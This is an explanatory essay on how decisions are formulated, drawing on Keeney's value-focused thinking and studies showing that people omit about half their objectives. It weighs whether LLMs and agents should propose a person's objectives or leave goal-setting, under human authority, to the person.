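# Who sets the question and the objectives when AI helps with a decision

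## What formulating a decision involves

Formulating a decision means stating what someone has to decide, for whom, within what limits and by which objectives, before anyone compares the options. A family planning a weekend does this in a minute, often without noticing, while a ministry choosing the route of a road may spend months on it. Formulation is part of decision analysis, a discipline that helps people with hard choices by breaking them into parts and, where useful, putting numbers on the parts. People can get help with formulation from a consultant, a colleague or a checklist. They can now also get it from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer requests in ordinary language, and from agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose the steps themselves. Using AI this way raises the question of who sets the objectives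 for the decision.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose a student has two internship offers and a week to answer. Her question is which internship to take this summer. Her limits are the conditions she accepts at the outset: she can take only one internship, it must start in June, and it must be in a city where she can afford the rent. Her objectives are what she wants from the summer. Her alternatives are the courses of action open to her, and there may be more than two, since she could also ask one of the firms for a place on a different team. Before choosing, she has to judge the consequences, meaning how well each alternative does on each objective, and set weights, meaning how much a gain on one objective counts against a gain on another.

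Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst at Duke University, divides this sequence into two parts. In Keeney (2021), written for business readers, the front end covers the statement of the decision, the objectives and the alternatives, and the back end covers the consequences and the evaluation. In his method, value-focused thinking, people work out their objectives first, then use them to create and judge alternatives. He thinks the front end influences a decision much more than the back end does, though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured result.

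Public bodies teach much the same order. In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the UK Government Analysis Function has analysts structure the problem before they list options, ask about preferences or review results. USGS's *Participatory modeling and structured decision making*, written for natural resource managers, also puts the problem and the objectives before the possible actions. Without this guidance, people often start with an alternative. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A systematic approach to decisionmaking*, Keeney gives the example of someone who has had a rough week and proposes going to the regular spot. He would have that person first ask whether the point is to relax, see the family or be alone, because each answer suggests different places.

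Small changes in the question can lead to much worse decisions. Keeney describes a company whose expensive new product lost customers in a recession. According to market research, the price was the cause, so the division manager asked how to cut the product's cost. Sales steadied for six months and then fell again, because the cheaper version had driven away loyal customers who had been paying for quality. Within a year the company could no longer sustain the product. Had the manager asked how to increase the product's profitability, the company could have considered advertising, better quality and even a higher price. The question about cost excluded these alternatives before anyone evaluated them.

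The remedy in *Value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, a digest of Keeney's book on the method, is to make the question wide enough to include every action the person could take to affect the objective. Constraints need the same care. Keeney warns that people discard an alternative that far exceeds four of their five constraints and just misses the fifth, although it may be much better than one that barely meets all five.

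Formulating a decision also involves identifying whom it is for. The Government Analysis Function's guide calls the person who commissions an analysis the owner of the question. Among those who contribute to the answer, it distinguishes decision stakeholders, who supply preferences, from subject matter experts, who supply evidence on how the options perform and should keep their preferences to themselves in that role.

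### Fundamental and means objectives

An objective is something a person wants to achieve through a decision, usually written as a verb and an object, such as "minimize cost". Keeney advises people to write down whatever they care about in any form and tidy the wording afterwards. Tidying can show that a single word covers more than one objective. A factory manager deciding how to handle solid waste may list "the environment" and then find that it covers two objectives, one about short-term damage and one about long-term damage.

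Some objectives, called means objectives, matter only because they help to achieve others. In Keeney's example, a firm wants to maximize sales to maximize income, and to maximize income to maximize profit, so sales and income are means objectives. If profit serves no other objective on the list, it is a fundamental objective, one that matters for its own sake in the decision at hand. The usual test is to keep asking why an objective matters until the answer is no longer another objective.

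The wording of an objective does not show whether it is a means to something else or fundamental, that is, valued for its own sake. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge", which is a means to a higher salary for someone who takes a course only to get a raise, but fundamental for someone who enjoys knowing the subject. Two people can face the same decision, write down the same objective and need different analyses, so anyone who draws up a list for another person has to ask that person which kind each objective is.

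Means objectives help people think of alternatives. A firm that wants more sales, for example, can look for ways to get them. But people should score the alternatives only against fundamental objectives, because scoring both sales and profit counts part of the same benefit twice. Scoring means objectives can also favour one route to a goal over others. The Government Analysis Function's guide gives the example of a training centre that wants to maximize its training capacity. The centre can list indoor and outdoor capacity under that objective, since they are kinds of capacity, but it should leave out the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to raise capacity.

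### What makes a set of objectives good

Keeney also set out nine properties that a set of objectives should have. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert restate these properties and use them to score objectives written by generative AI. Each property rules something out for the student with two offers.

| Property | What it asks for | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Only objectives that the person must consider to find the best alternative | "Have a desk by the window" |
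| Controllable | The choice of alternative can affect the result | "See the job market improve by graduation" |
| Complete | Everything that might reasonably sway the choice | A list that leaves out pay, for a student who needs the money |
| Measurable | A clear measure can capture each objective | "Have a good summer" |
| Operational | Someone can obtain the information needed to judge the alternatives | "Have a manager who will still be a friend in ten years" |
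| Decomposable | The person can judge each objective separately and then combine the judgements | "Shorten the commute" next to "work from home", since the commute stops mattering to someone who stays at home |
| Nonredundant | No concern counts twice | "Maximize pay" next to "maximize savings from pay" |
| Concise | Similar objectives form one group | Separate entries for wage, bonus and housing allowance |
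| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow the wording | "Maximize human-capital accretion" |

A reader can check each objective separately for whether it is controllable, measurable, operational and understandable, but has to look at the objectives together to judge completeness, redundancy, conciseness and decomposability. The properties also conflict with each other. Adding objectives makes a list more likely to be complete but less likely to be concise, so a long list of sensible objectives can still be a poor set.

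### The additive value model

Once the objectives are in place, the standard way to compare alternatives is the additive value model. It scores each alternative on each objective, multiplies the scores by weights and adds the results:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x)

Here x is an alternative, vᵢ(x) is its score on objective i, wᵢ is the weight of that objective, and V(x) is the overall value. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the student has three objectives (pay, résumé value and learning whether the field suits her) and scores internships A and B on each from 0 to 1.

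| Objective | Weight | A: score | A: weighted | B: score | B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Résumé value | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Learning whether the field suits her | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.66** | | **0.69** |

B scores higher, 0.69 to 0.66. A leads by 0.18 on pay and résumé value combined, but B leads by 0.21 on learning about the field. Résumé value would be a means objective in a plan for a whole career, but the student can treat it as an end in a choice about one summer, provided they don't also score the later jobs it might bring.

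An objective's weight has to reflect how much the person values going from the worst level to the best on that objective, compared with doing so on another. Safety may matter enormously and still deserve a small weight if the options barely differ on it. Inexperienced analysts often collect weights as ratings of importance, a practice the Government Analysis Function's guide rejects.

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, shows how to ask for weights properly. A buyer imagines having a house that is the worst on every count, at £220,000, far from the centre, without character and only 500 square feet. The buyer then ranks four possible improvements, which are cutting the price to £120,000, moving the house to the central zone, giving it character and enlarging it to 700 square feet, and says how much each is worth relative to the favourite. In Morton's example, the price cut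 comes first and scores 1, the move scores 0.85, the extra space 0.5 and the character 0.3. Dividing each score by their total of 2.65 gives weights of about 0.38 for price, 0.32 for location, 0.19 for size and 0.11 for character.

Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies. For the student, a gain of 0.3 on the pay scale is worth as much as a gain of 0.4 on the learning scale, because each adds 0.12 to the total.

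Scores on different objectives can validly be added only if the rate at which a person would trade one objective for another does not depend on how a third turns out. Analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence. An answer of "it depends" is a warning sign that the condition may not hold. Morton's house buyer, for example, wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once she has the other. Replacing both with "facilities for exercise" solves the problem. But rewording the objectives does not always work. Health economists multiply years of life by quality of life instead of adding the two, because an extension of zero years is worth nothing however good the health.

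Even when the condition holds, the model shows only which alternative fits the preferences the person has stated. The arithmetic cannot recover an objective that nobody listed. Morton stresses that criteria do not exist out in the world, so the people who decide have to discuss them and agree on them.

### Where an AI system can contribute

An AI system can contribute to the formulation by restating the question, by proposing objectives or by setting subgoals.

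Restating the question comes first. Suppose the student types, "Should I take internship A?" An LLM might instead answer the question of which of the two offers would do more for her career. That question is clearer than hers because, as Keeney points out, "whether to" questions leave the other alternatives unstated. But it is also narrower. If she partly wanted the summer to find out whether she likes the field, the new question leaves out that objective before anyone has scored the offers.

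She might instead ask an LLM what to consider in choosing an internship. It might propose pay, mentoring, the firm's reputation and the chance of a permanent job as objectives, and she can keep or strike each one. Simon and Siebert made similar requests for organizational and policy decisions. A plain-language request to GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, produced 20 objectives for evacuating large buildings. Such a list affects which rows the student's table has, and so which scores and weights she will need.

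Subgoals, which are intermediate aims on the way to a larger goal, arise when she hands over a task. Suppose she tells an agent to find her a better offer. The agent may search for openings at large firms, rewrite her résumé to suit them and aim to send thirty applications by Friday. Each of these subgoals is a means objective, so its worth depends on what it helps her achieve. Thirty applications to large firms may well serve her objectives of pay and résumé value but may do little to help her learn whether the field suits her. An agent can also act on a subgoal before she has seen it, whereas a proposed list of objectives waits for her approval.

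None of these contributions fits the roles in the Government Analysis Function's guide. An AI system does not own the question and is not one of the people whose preferences should count. The closest role is the subject matter expert, who reports how the options perform, but an AI system that proposes objectives goes beyond that role.

There are three competing views of how AI should help people formulate a decision. The first is that people need help finding their objectives, because Bond and colleagues found that they leave out nearly half of the objectives they later call relevant. The second is that people should set the goals themselves and use AI to look for ways of reaching them. The third is that people probably don't have a finished set of objectives to find or protect, and instead form their objectives while deciding. The disagreement is largely about the evidence on how much of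 a decision its formulation settles, how good AI-proposed objectives are, how a restated question or a ready-made list affects a person's own thinking, whether people act on goals that an AI wrote, and whether they notice when an AI has set their goals.

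## The case for helping people find their objectives

Keeney and other decision analysts think people need help finding their objectives because they usually decide by finding out what is available and choosing the best of it. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney calls this alternative-focused thinking. His example is John, a university senior who wants to work for a few years before business school. John interviews with six firms that recruit on campus, gets three offers, hears of two likely openings back home and chooses among five jobs that other people have defined.

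Keeney then has John start again, this time by working out what he wants from those years, such as useful skills, a better chance of admission to a top business school and life in another part of the country. John looks for jobs that would give him these things, including jobs at firms that never visited his campus, and then tries to get offers for the best ones.

Keeney thinks people learn early to start from options because others keep presenting them with closed sets of choices. A parent asks a child whether to wear the red pyjamas or the green ones, and later a doctor offers the same person chemotherapy, radiation or surgery. He concedes that starting from values takes more time and effort. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he accepts moving back and forth between objectives and options, provided values come first.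 People who set air pollution standards have usually looked at the concentration of each pollutant. If they had started by asking the people affected what they valued, they would also have heard about health, visibility and jobs.

### How value-focused thinking works

The method begins with a sentence that starts with "decide", such as "Decide which internship to take this summer". Keeney advises people to draft several versions, partly because people making a series of small decisions can overlook a larger one. When employees first asked to work from home, managers probably granted or refused the requests for different reasons. Companies later realized they needed to decide on a policy, with criteria for granting permission, checks on the quality of the work and rules for withdrawing permission.

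The person next writes a wish list of everything they care about in the decision. They write it alone, keep every idea for now, and try for a few more when the ideas run out. Keeney puts this step before asking for advice because other people's suggestions can anchor a person's thinking, keeping it close to those suggestions so that the person misses other things.

The person then uses prompts to lengthen the list. Here is how some of Keeney's prompts might work for the student with two internship offers.

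| Prompt | Question for the student | What she might add |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined options | What would a perfect internship be like, and a terrible one? | "Have a manager with time to teach" |
| Feelings | What emotions does the choice stir up, and why? | "Stay within reach of family" |
| Constraints | Why does the internship have to start in June? | "Keep August free" |
| Other perspectives | What would a classmate want from the same offers? | "Meet people who work in the field" |
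| Regret | Which outcome would she be sorry about in September? | "Avoid a summer of routine tasks" |

She does this before asking other people, ideally ones who have faced the same choice, what they would take into account. If a friend just tells her to take internship A, she should ask why, because the reasons may include an objective she missed. Analysts who work with organizations also ask each person what other stakeholders might want, according to the chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*. In a group, each member writes a separate list before anyone shares one.

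The objectives already on the list can lead to more. For each one, Keeney has people ask what they mean by it, why it is important and how they could achieve it. Someone who wants "interesting work" may find that this means working on substantial problems, having enjoyable colleagues and avoiding legal disputes.

Asking why an objective matters can also widen the range of options. The summary of Keeney's book gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which might want to minimize carbon monoxide emissions. Emissions matter because they raise the concentration of the gas in the air, which exposes people to more of it and harms their health. An agency trying to minimize the harm to health has more tools than one that only tries to cut emissions. The questions have to stop somewhere, though. Someone choosing what to have for dinner could follow them up to quality of life, but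 most ways to improve that have nothing to do with dinner.

After sorting the list into means and fundamental objectives, the person uses the objectives to create alternatives. They ask what would achieve each objective alone and what would achieve pairs and larger groups of objectives together, then combine the best parts of the results.

Keeney tried using objectives to prompt new ideas at a workshop on evacuating large buildings, held after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001. More than thirty specialists, in fields from firefighting to architecture, first listed 221 ways to improve evacuation. They then wrote 361 objectives, which Keeney and two colleagues merged into 19. Using those 19, the specialists came up with another 179 ways, and some of the most useful and feasible were new to everyone there. However, the workshop had no comparison group, so a second day of thinking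 might have produced some of these ideas without the objectives.

Experiments with comparison groups have had mixed results. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Orfelio León, people who began with objectives produced more alternatives, and more varied ones, than people who began with solutions. In *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* (2011), Selart and Johansen asked 65 human resources employees of a large Swedish organization how it could save 20,000 kronor. Employees who worked from objectives produced fewer ideas, about 12 each, compared with 16 to 19 for those who worked from alternatives. The researchers, who rated the ideas without knowing which group had written them, found the objectives group's ideas more innovative, scoring them 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.4. But the researchers had supplied the objectives, so they tested only part of the method.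 Some of the objectives group's ideas, such as expanding staff health programmes, would probably also cost money before they saved any.

### How much people leave out

Analysts had generally assumed that anyone who knew a subject well could list their own objectives for a decision about it. Bond and colleagues doubted this and quoted a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin wrote that hard cases are hard because the reasons for and against are never all in mind at once. They ran three studies with business students, each with the same four steps:

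1. The students write down every objective that they consider relevant to a decision they know well.
2. They read a master list, which is a long list of possible objectives, and tick the ones that are relevant to them.
3. They match the objectives they wrote to the ones they ticked. A ticked objective with a match is self-generated, and a ticked objective without a match is recognized.
4. They rank or rate the objectives by importance.

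One written objective can match several on the master list, so a student who wrote a general objective does not automatically miss every specific version of it.

In Study 1, 84 full-time MBA students at a charity event imagined they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down their objectives for the choice. The page had room for 19, and nobody wrote more than 14. In Study 2, 102 executive MBA students considered the same decision. They circled their ten most important objectives and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Bond and colleagues added the delay in case students in Study 1 had favoured their own objectives, or had seen how many they missed and overrated those.

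Study 3 was about a decision the students still had to make. The researchers recruited 33 first-year MBA students who were looking for a summer internship, paid them $20 each and gave them a week to think about their objectives. They told the students to return to the question several times, encouraged them to consult others and sent a reminder after about three days.

The table gives the averages for the students whose answers Bond and colleagues could use.

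| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Decision | Business school, already chosen | Business school, already chosen | Internship, not yet chosen |
| Objectives on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students left out 53% to 56% of the objectives they ticked, slightly more than the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract. The difference between recognized and self-generated objectives was statistically significant only in Study 1, so "about half" is a fair summary.

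Some of the objectives that students missed were important to them. In Study 1, an average of 1.4 of a student's top five objectives, and 4.0 of the top ten, were ones the student recognized but had not written down. If importance had no bearing on what students remembered, the figure for the top five would have been about 2.8. Students were thus better at remembering what mattered most to them, but they were still far from reliable, since 10% failed to write down their single most important objective and 71% missed at least one of their top five.

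The students in Study 2 did worse, with 35% missing their most important objective and 79% missing at least one of their top five. Within the top ten, recognized objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and self-generated ones 5.1, where 1 is the most important. Bond and colleagues suggest that the delay may have removed a bias towards the students' own ideas. But the two studies had different participants, which could also explain the rise from 10% to 35%.

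In Study 3 the students used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate every objective they had ticked. Self-generated objectives averaged 7.4 and recognized ones 6.8. To check that the students were paying attention, Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and which no student had written. It averaged 2.9. Everyone also rated "helps me improve my communication skills", a reasonable objective that only five students had ticked, and it averaged 4.7. The lower averages for these two objectives show that the students did not give high ratings to everything they read.

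Keeney describes a larger study in which 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship as part of a homework assignment. They wrote 6.4 objectives on average and then ticked 20.1 on a master list of 32. On average, the objectives they had missed were almost as important (7.23) as those they had written (7.28).

People overlook alternatives in much the same way. Keeney and a colleague asked more than 200 students in Germany how they could get more out of an upcoming internship. The students thought of an average of 6.7 ways and picked another 11.3 from a list of 31. Only 44% had thought of the option they later ranked first.

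### The Seagate Software case

Students filling in a form may try less hard than executives running a company. Keeney's *Developing a Foundation for Strategy at Seagate Software* (1999) describes his work with executives at a software business that the disc-drive maker Seagate Technology began building in 1995 by buying other companies. After more than a dozen acquisitions, Seagate needed to turn them into a single company with common aims. Keeney interviewed 12 executives, including former owners of the acquired firms, for about an hour each. He asked about their hopes and plans for the company, and then about groups they had barely mentioned, such as customers, shareholders and society. Afterwards he sent each executive a list of the objectives they had named and invited changes.

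The combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories. Bond and colleagues report that the executives had each named between 8 and 23 of them, with an average of 14.2, or 36%. Half of the executives named no objectives about contributing to customer value, and only one named any about contributing to society. When Keeney presented the combined list, the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve. Steve Luczo, who was building the company, later wrote that the work had helped integrate it and guide its decisions.

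The 36% is not directly comparable with the students' results, because the executives approved the list as a group, and Bond and colleagues do not report that each executive ticked the objectives he or she personally held. A list pooled from 12 people with different jobs will also be longer than any one person's list, even if nobody has forgotten anything. The case is good evidence that no single executive could have written the company's objectives alone, but weaker evidence that the executives had forgotten objectives of their own.

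### How well the finding holds up

The students may not have tried very hard. Bond and colleagues reply that if so, the students who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognized the most. In Study 1, the correlation between the two numbers was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. This reply is weak, because conscientious students may both write and recognize more objectives, which would hide the effect of low effort in the others. Study 3 is a better answer, because participants had a week to reflect, were paid and faced a real decision, and the gap was still about as large.

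Some students may have ticked extra objectives to look thorough. Bond and colleagues think this unlikely because the participants were anonymous and because people would be unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. But in Studies 2 and 3 the researchers emailed each student a personal list, so the anonymity was probably incomplete. The bogus objective does not rule out ticking for show either, because it appeared only at the rating stage. It shows that students rated with care, but not how carefully they had ticked.

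The matching introduced errors in both directions. Students matched their own objectives to the master list generously; one, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". Stricter matching would have made their own lists look even less complete. But the main count ignored written objectives that had no counterpart on the master list, an average of 1.8 per student in Study 1. Including them brings the students' own objectives to 7.8, compared with 7.6 they recognized but hadn't written, and lowers the share left out from 56% to 49%.

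A more serious problem is that entries on the master lists overlap. The internship list separates enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs, landing a prestigious internship and working at a respected company. A student who missed all four may have missed only one or two distinct concerns. Bond and colleagues also counted means and fundamental objectives together, so several missed objectives could be means to the same end. The figure of "half" therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided their lists. This matters less for the finding that many students missed their own top objective, especially since they could be so generous in matching their objectives to the list.

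The participants in all three studies were business students, and only 160 gave usable answers. *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) instead tested 71 stakeholders in five decisions about regional wastewater systems in Switzerland. Working unaided, the stakeholders named only 3.3 objectives on average and consistently missed some they later considered important.

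Haag and colleagues also tested whether it helped to give people categories to think about, ask them to take another person's perspective or show them a master list. Only the master list made a substantial difference, raising the average to 12 objectives. This supports the view that people need outside help, but it counts against part of Keeney's method, which includes prompting people to imagine another person's perspective. *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, a 2010 paper by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, reports further experiments on which prompts work.

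### From the master list to AI

If people can recognize their objectives much better than they can recall them, the obvious remedy is to show them a good list. Bond and colleagues note that such master lists take time to make and are rarely available. They suggest substitutes such as consumer guides, conversations with people facing the same choice, and trial periods, like renting a house before buying it. Each suits only some decisions. A consumer guide can help someone choose a car, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to move in with an ageing parent.

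An LLM can list many possible objectives for either decision within seconds. Citing work by Bond and colleagues, Simon and Siebert argue that generative AI can help with the objectives people miss, though it won't solve the problem entirely. They want a decision analyst involved in organizational and policy decisions, but expect AI to help with smaller personal decisions even without one. They also think AI could train people to find their objectives themselves. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) quotes Keeney on two AI-written lists of objectives for evacuating large buildings. He called them "better than most individuals could create", but added that neither was fit for evaluating alternatives, since both included means objectives.

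The studies, however, tested lists written by people who had more information to draw on than an LLM usually does. Bond and colleagues wrote the first list with help from former MBA students, and for the internship study they drew on what the participants themselves had submitted. An LLM usually has only the user's description of the decision and what it learned in training. For public decisions, a small group of people may also be able to identify the objectives. In the Swiss study, five to nine stakeholders were enough to produce all 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each case.

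Keeney favours this kind of help but has people write their own wish list before they ask anyone for suggestions. Simon and Siebert likewise advise people to brainstorm before they look at the AI's list. An LLM would then replace the friend or colleague the student consults once she has run out of ideas. She would still decide which of its suggestions to keep, just as the students in the experiments decided which objectives to tick. Bond and colleagues took each tick as a sign that the student had cared about that objective all along.

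## The case for leaving the goals to the person

In an older view of computers, people choose the objectives. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to "set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations". Computers would do the routine work in between, such as running calculations, testing models against data and plotting graphs.

Licklider, a psychologist, based this partly on his own experience. In 1957 he tracked his time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He also admitted that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. A machine that did the clerical work could leave him freer to choose his goals on their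 merits.

The rest of his paper is less strict about who does what. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He also wanted computers to help with "the formulative parts of technical problems", such as by exposing flaws in a person's reasoning. So his division of labour was a forecast about the machines he expected, and it allowed computers to help formulate the question.

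Some later defenders of the view still base it on what machines cannot do. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) argues that people should set the goals because AI has no intrinsic ability to seek out problems. That reason no longer holds up well, since *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, already includes a category for research questions that an AI system came up with.

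Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. They still want accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

At least one AI developer works roughly as Licklider expected. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building an AI model of that name, analyses 769 task records from 56 people. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. AI proposed the chosen or rejected option in 16.9% of those decisions, compared with 55.4% of decisions about methods. The figures come from the participants' own accounts and cannot show whether another division of the work would have gone better or worse.

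### Authority

One argument for leaving goals to people is that only the person deciding can settle what counts as better for them. Heidari and Mohseni make this argument about whole communities, using the example of an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Relying on an exact prediction of which research the public would favour would likewise bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about.

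The analogy fits a single person less well, since the student choosing an internship has nobody to outvote. But a friend who correctly guesses that she will take internship B still cannot accept the offer for her. Similarly, a correct guess about her objectives does not seem to commit her to them.

People can keep authority over the goals and still get a lot of help from AI, however. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that propose research agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging the proposals, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and have real power to reject them. They also want a named researcher to answer for each question, partly because nobody can observe whether a researcher really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first.

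People who keep full authority may still use it only to approve. *Atria Dawn* reports its researchers' worry about becoming reviewers who can only say "yes". Over four weeks of the project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5, so a typical instruction covered more work that nobody had inspected closely.

### Information

An AI system may also know too little about a person to set their goals. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that the person's priorities, constraints and aspirations may not be visible to the system. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and each purpose calls for a different summary. Access to more of the person's files only partly solves the problem, because documents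 and messages mostly record what someone has done rather than what they want to happen next.

*Atria Dawn* suggests that missing information matters in practice. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. In 35.2% of the tasks, work resumed after a person added context or clarified the requirements, the most common kind of human help. Some of that context was probably technical, so the figure does not measure how often agents misunderstood a goal.

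The argument from information is weaker than the argument from authority because it depends on what a particular system can access. An assistant that can read the student's email may already have her budget and start date. She also has incomplete information about her own objectives, as Bond and colleagues' experiments showed. Her knowledge is a good reason for an LLM to ask her what she wants from the summer before it restates her question, but a poor reason for her to work without the LLM.

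### Error

A mistake in the objective is hard to catch later, because people judge the results by that same objective. The manager in Keeney's example asked how to cut a product's cost, and the cheaper version was a success by that standard.

Agents can make such mistakes harder to notice. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes how an agent revises its plans within a framing of the problem that it did not produce. Suppose the student's agent sends thirty applications to large firms and gets no interviews. It may rewrite her résumé and try again without reconsidering whether she should be applying to large firms. The paper proposes storing the problem separately from the candidate answer, so that a bad result can change the problem as well as the plan.

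People also choose wrong objectives, so none of this establishes that a person should set them. Heidari and Mohseni add that the check on an objective should be independent of whoever proposed it. An AI system that is accurate in familiar areas may not be accurate in new ones, and people who rely entirely on that system cannot confirm its accuracy there. Heidari and Mohseni also worry that if every researcher asks one system which questions to pursue, the range of questions will narrow, although they accept that better systems might correct for this by deliberately varying their assumptions.

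People may also catch the error later. Keeney's company did, because its loyal customers left and its managers cared about more than cost. People still care about the things they left off a list, so they can notice when one of them goes badly, which a system that works only from the list cannot do. This is a strong reason for people to review the objectives as results come in, whoever wrote them, but a weaker one for insisting that people write the first version.

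### Learning

People may also come to understand a question by formulating it themselves. The philosopher John Dewey and, later, Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, treated setting a problem as part of the inquiry into it. Cohn (2026), a mathematician, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot tell what they need to know, so the mathematical questions non-mathematicians formulate are unlikely to be the ones that would help them most. He also thinks nobody gains deep understanding passively, even from a skilled teacher. On this view, a person who accepts a ready-made question saves time but is less able to formulate later ones.

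Cohn's point also supports getting help, because a person who cannot tell what to ask needs someone to improve the question. He concludes that applied mathematics often requires close collaboration between people with different expertise.

People can also learn a lot from a question they did not think of. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. The theorem states that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for every higher power. He started by looking at the gaps between consecutive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was a cube. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that repeating this with nth powers always leads to a constant sequence of n!, the product of the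 whole numbers from 1 to n. He never proved the theorem, but when teachers later covered these sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers took his goal from someone else and then set the smaller questions himself. His story suggests that the learning comes from reworking a question, which a person can also do with one that an LLM proposes. How much the learning matters depends on the decision. The student will choose jobs again, so practice in working out what she wants may be worth more to her than a slightly better summer, while someone buying a washing machine has less to gain from such practice.

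### Recording whose goals they are

Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose combining AI help with human control by storing a person's goals as a graph that both the person and the AI system can consult and revise. The graph describes each goal through seven questions and records where its contents came from. One of the student's goals might look like this.

| Question | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
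| What? | Find an internship that shows whether the field suits her | She wrote it |
| Why? | Choose a career | She wrote it |
| Who? | The student | She wrote it |
| Who else? | Recruiters at the two firms | The system inferred it and she endorsed it |
| When? | Start in June | The system inferred it and she endorsed it |
| Where? | Her email and her résumé file | The system inferred it and she endorsed it |
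| How? | Send thirty applications to large firms | The system proposed it and she has not endorsed it |

The answer to "why" links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and the answer to "how" links it to its subgoals. A history records every change. Goals the system has only inferred remain provisional, and the system should ask when different readings of a goal would lead to very different actions. The student could then question the plan to apply to large firms before the agent carried it out.

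Under Molinaro and colleagues' proposal, the system may infer candidate goals from a person's documents and activity, suggest other ways to word them and recommend changes as the work goes on. They justify this partly by citing Bond and colleagues' finding that people omit objectives they later recognize as important. But they leave it to the person to shape and endorse the goals that guide the system, partly because, in one study, people acted more often on goals they had set themselves.

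The argument from authority requires only that the person endorse the goals, but the argument from learning also depends on who did the thinking. The record of sources would show which goals the student wrote and which she only approved. *From Formulation to Articulation* proposes a coarser record for research projects, with three levels: a person formulated the problem, an AI system changed it enough to alter the direction of the research, or the system originated it from broad guidance. Restating a person's problem does not count as originating one.

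Molinaro and colleagues have not tested the graph as a whole, and they acknowledge several difficulties. Asking people to endorse every change would burden them, so the system would have to make some updates by itself. Employers could use the graph to monitor staff or to dictate what they pursue. Even an accurate record would not guarantee that an agent acts on it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

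Mathematicians are now arguing about goals in a field where AI can do much of the work. In an August 2026 talk, the mathematician Terence Tao asked his audience to assume that AI would soon perform a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks. Mathematicians, he said, would then have to think about their goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

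On 11 September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new methods, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of solutions will cut this process short.

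In decision analysis terms, they regard solving problems as a means objective and understanding as the fundamental one. If they are right, this is an example of the error that a benchmark cannot reveal, because the number of solved problems could keep rising while mathematicians understood less of the new work.

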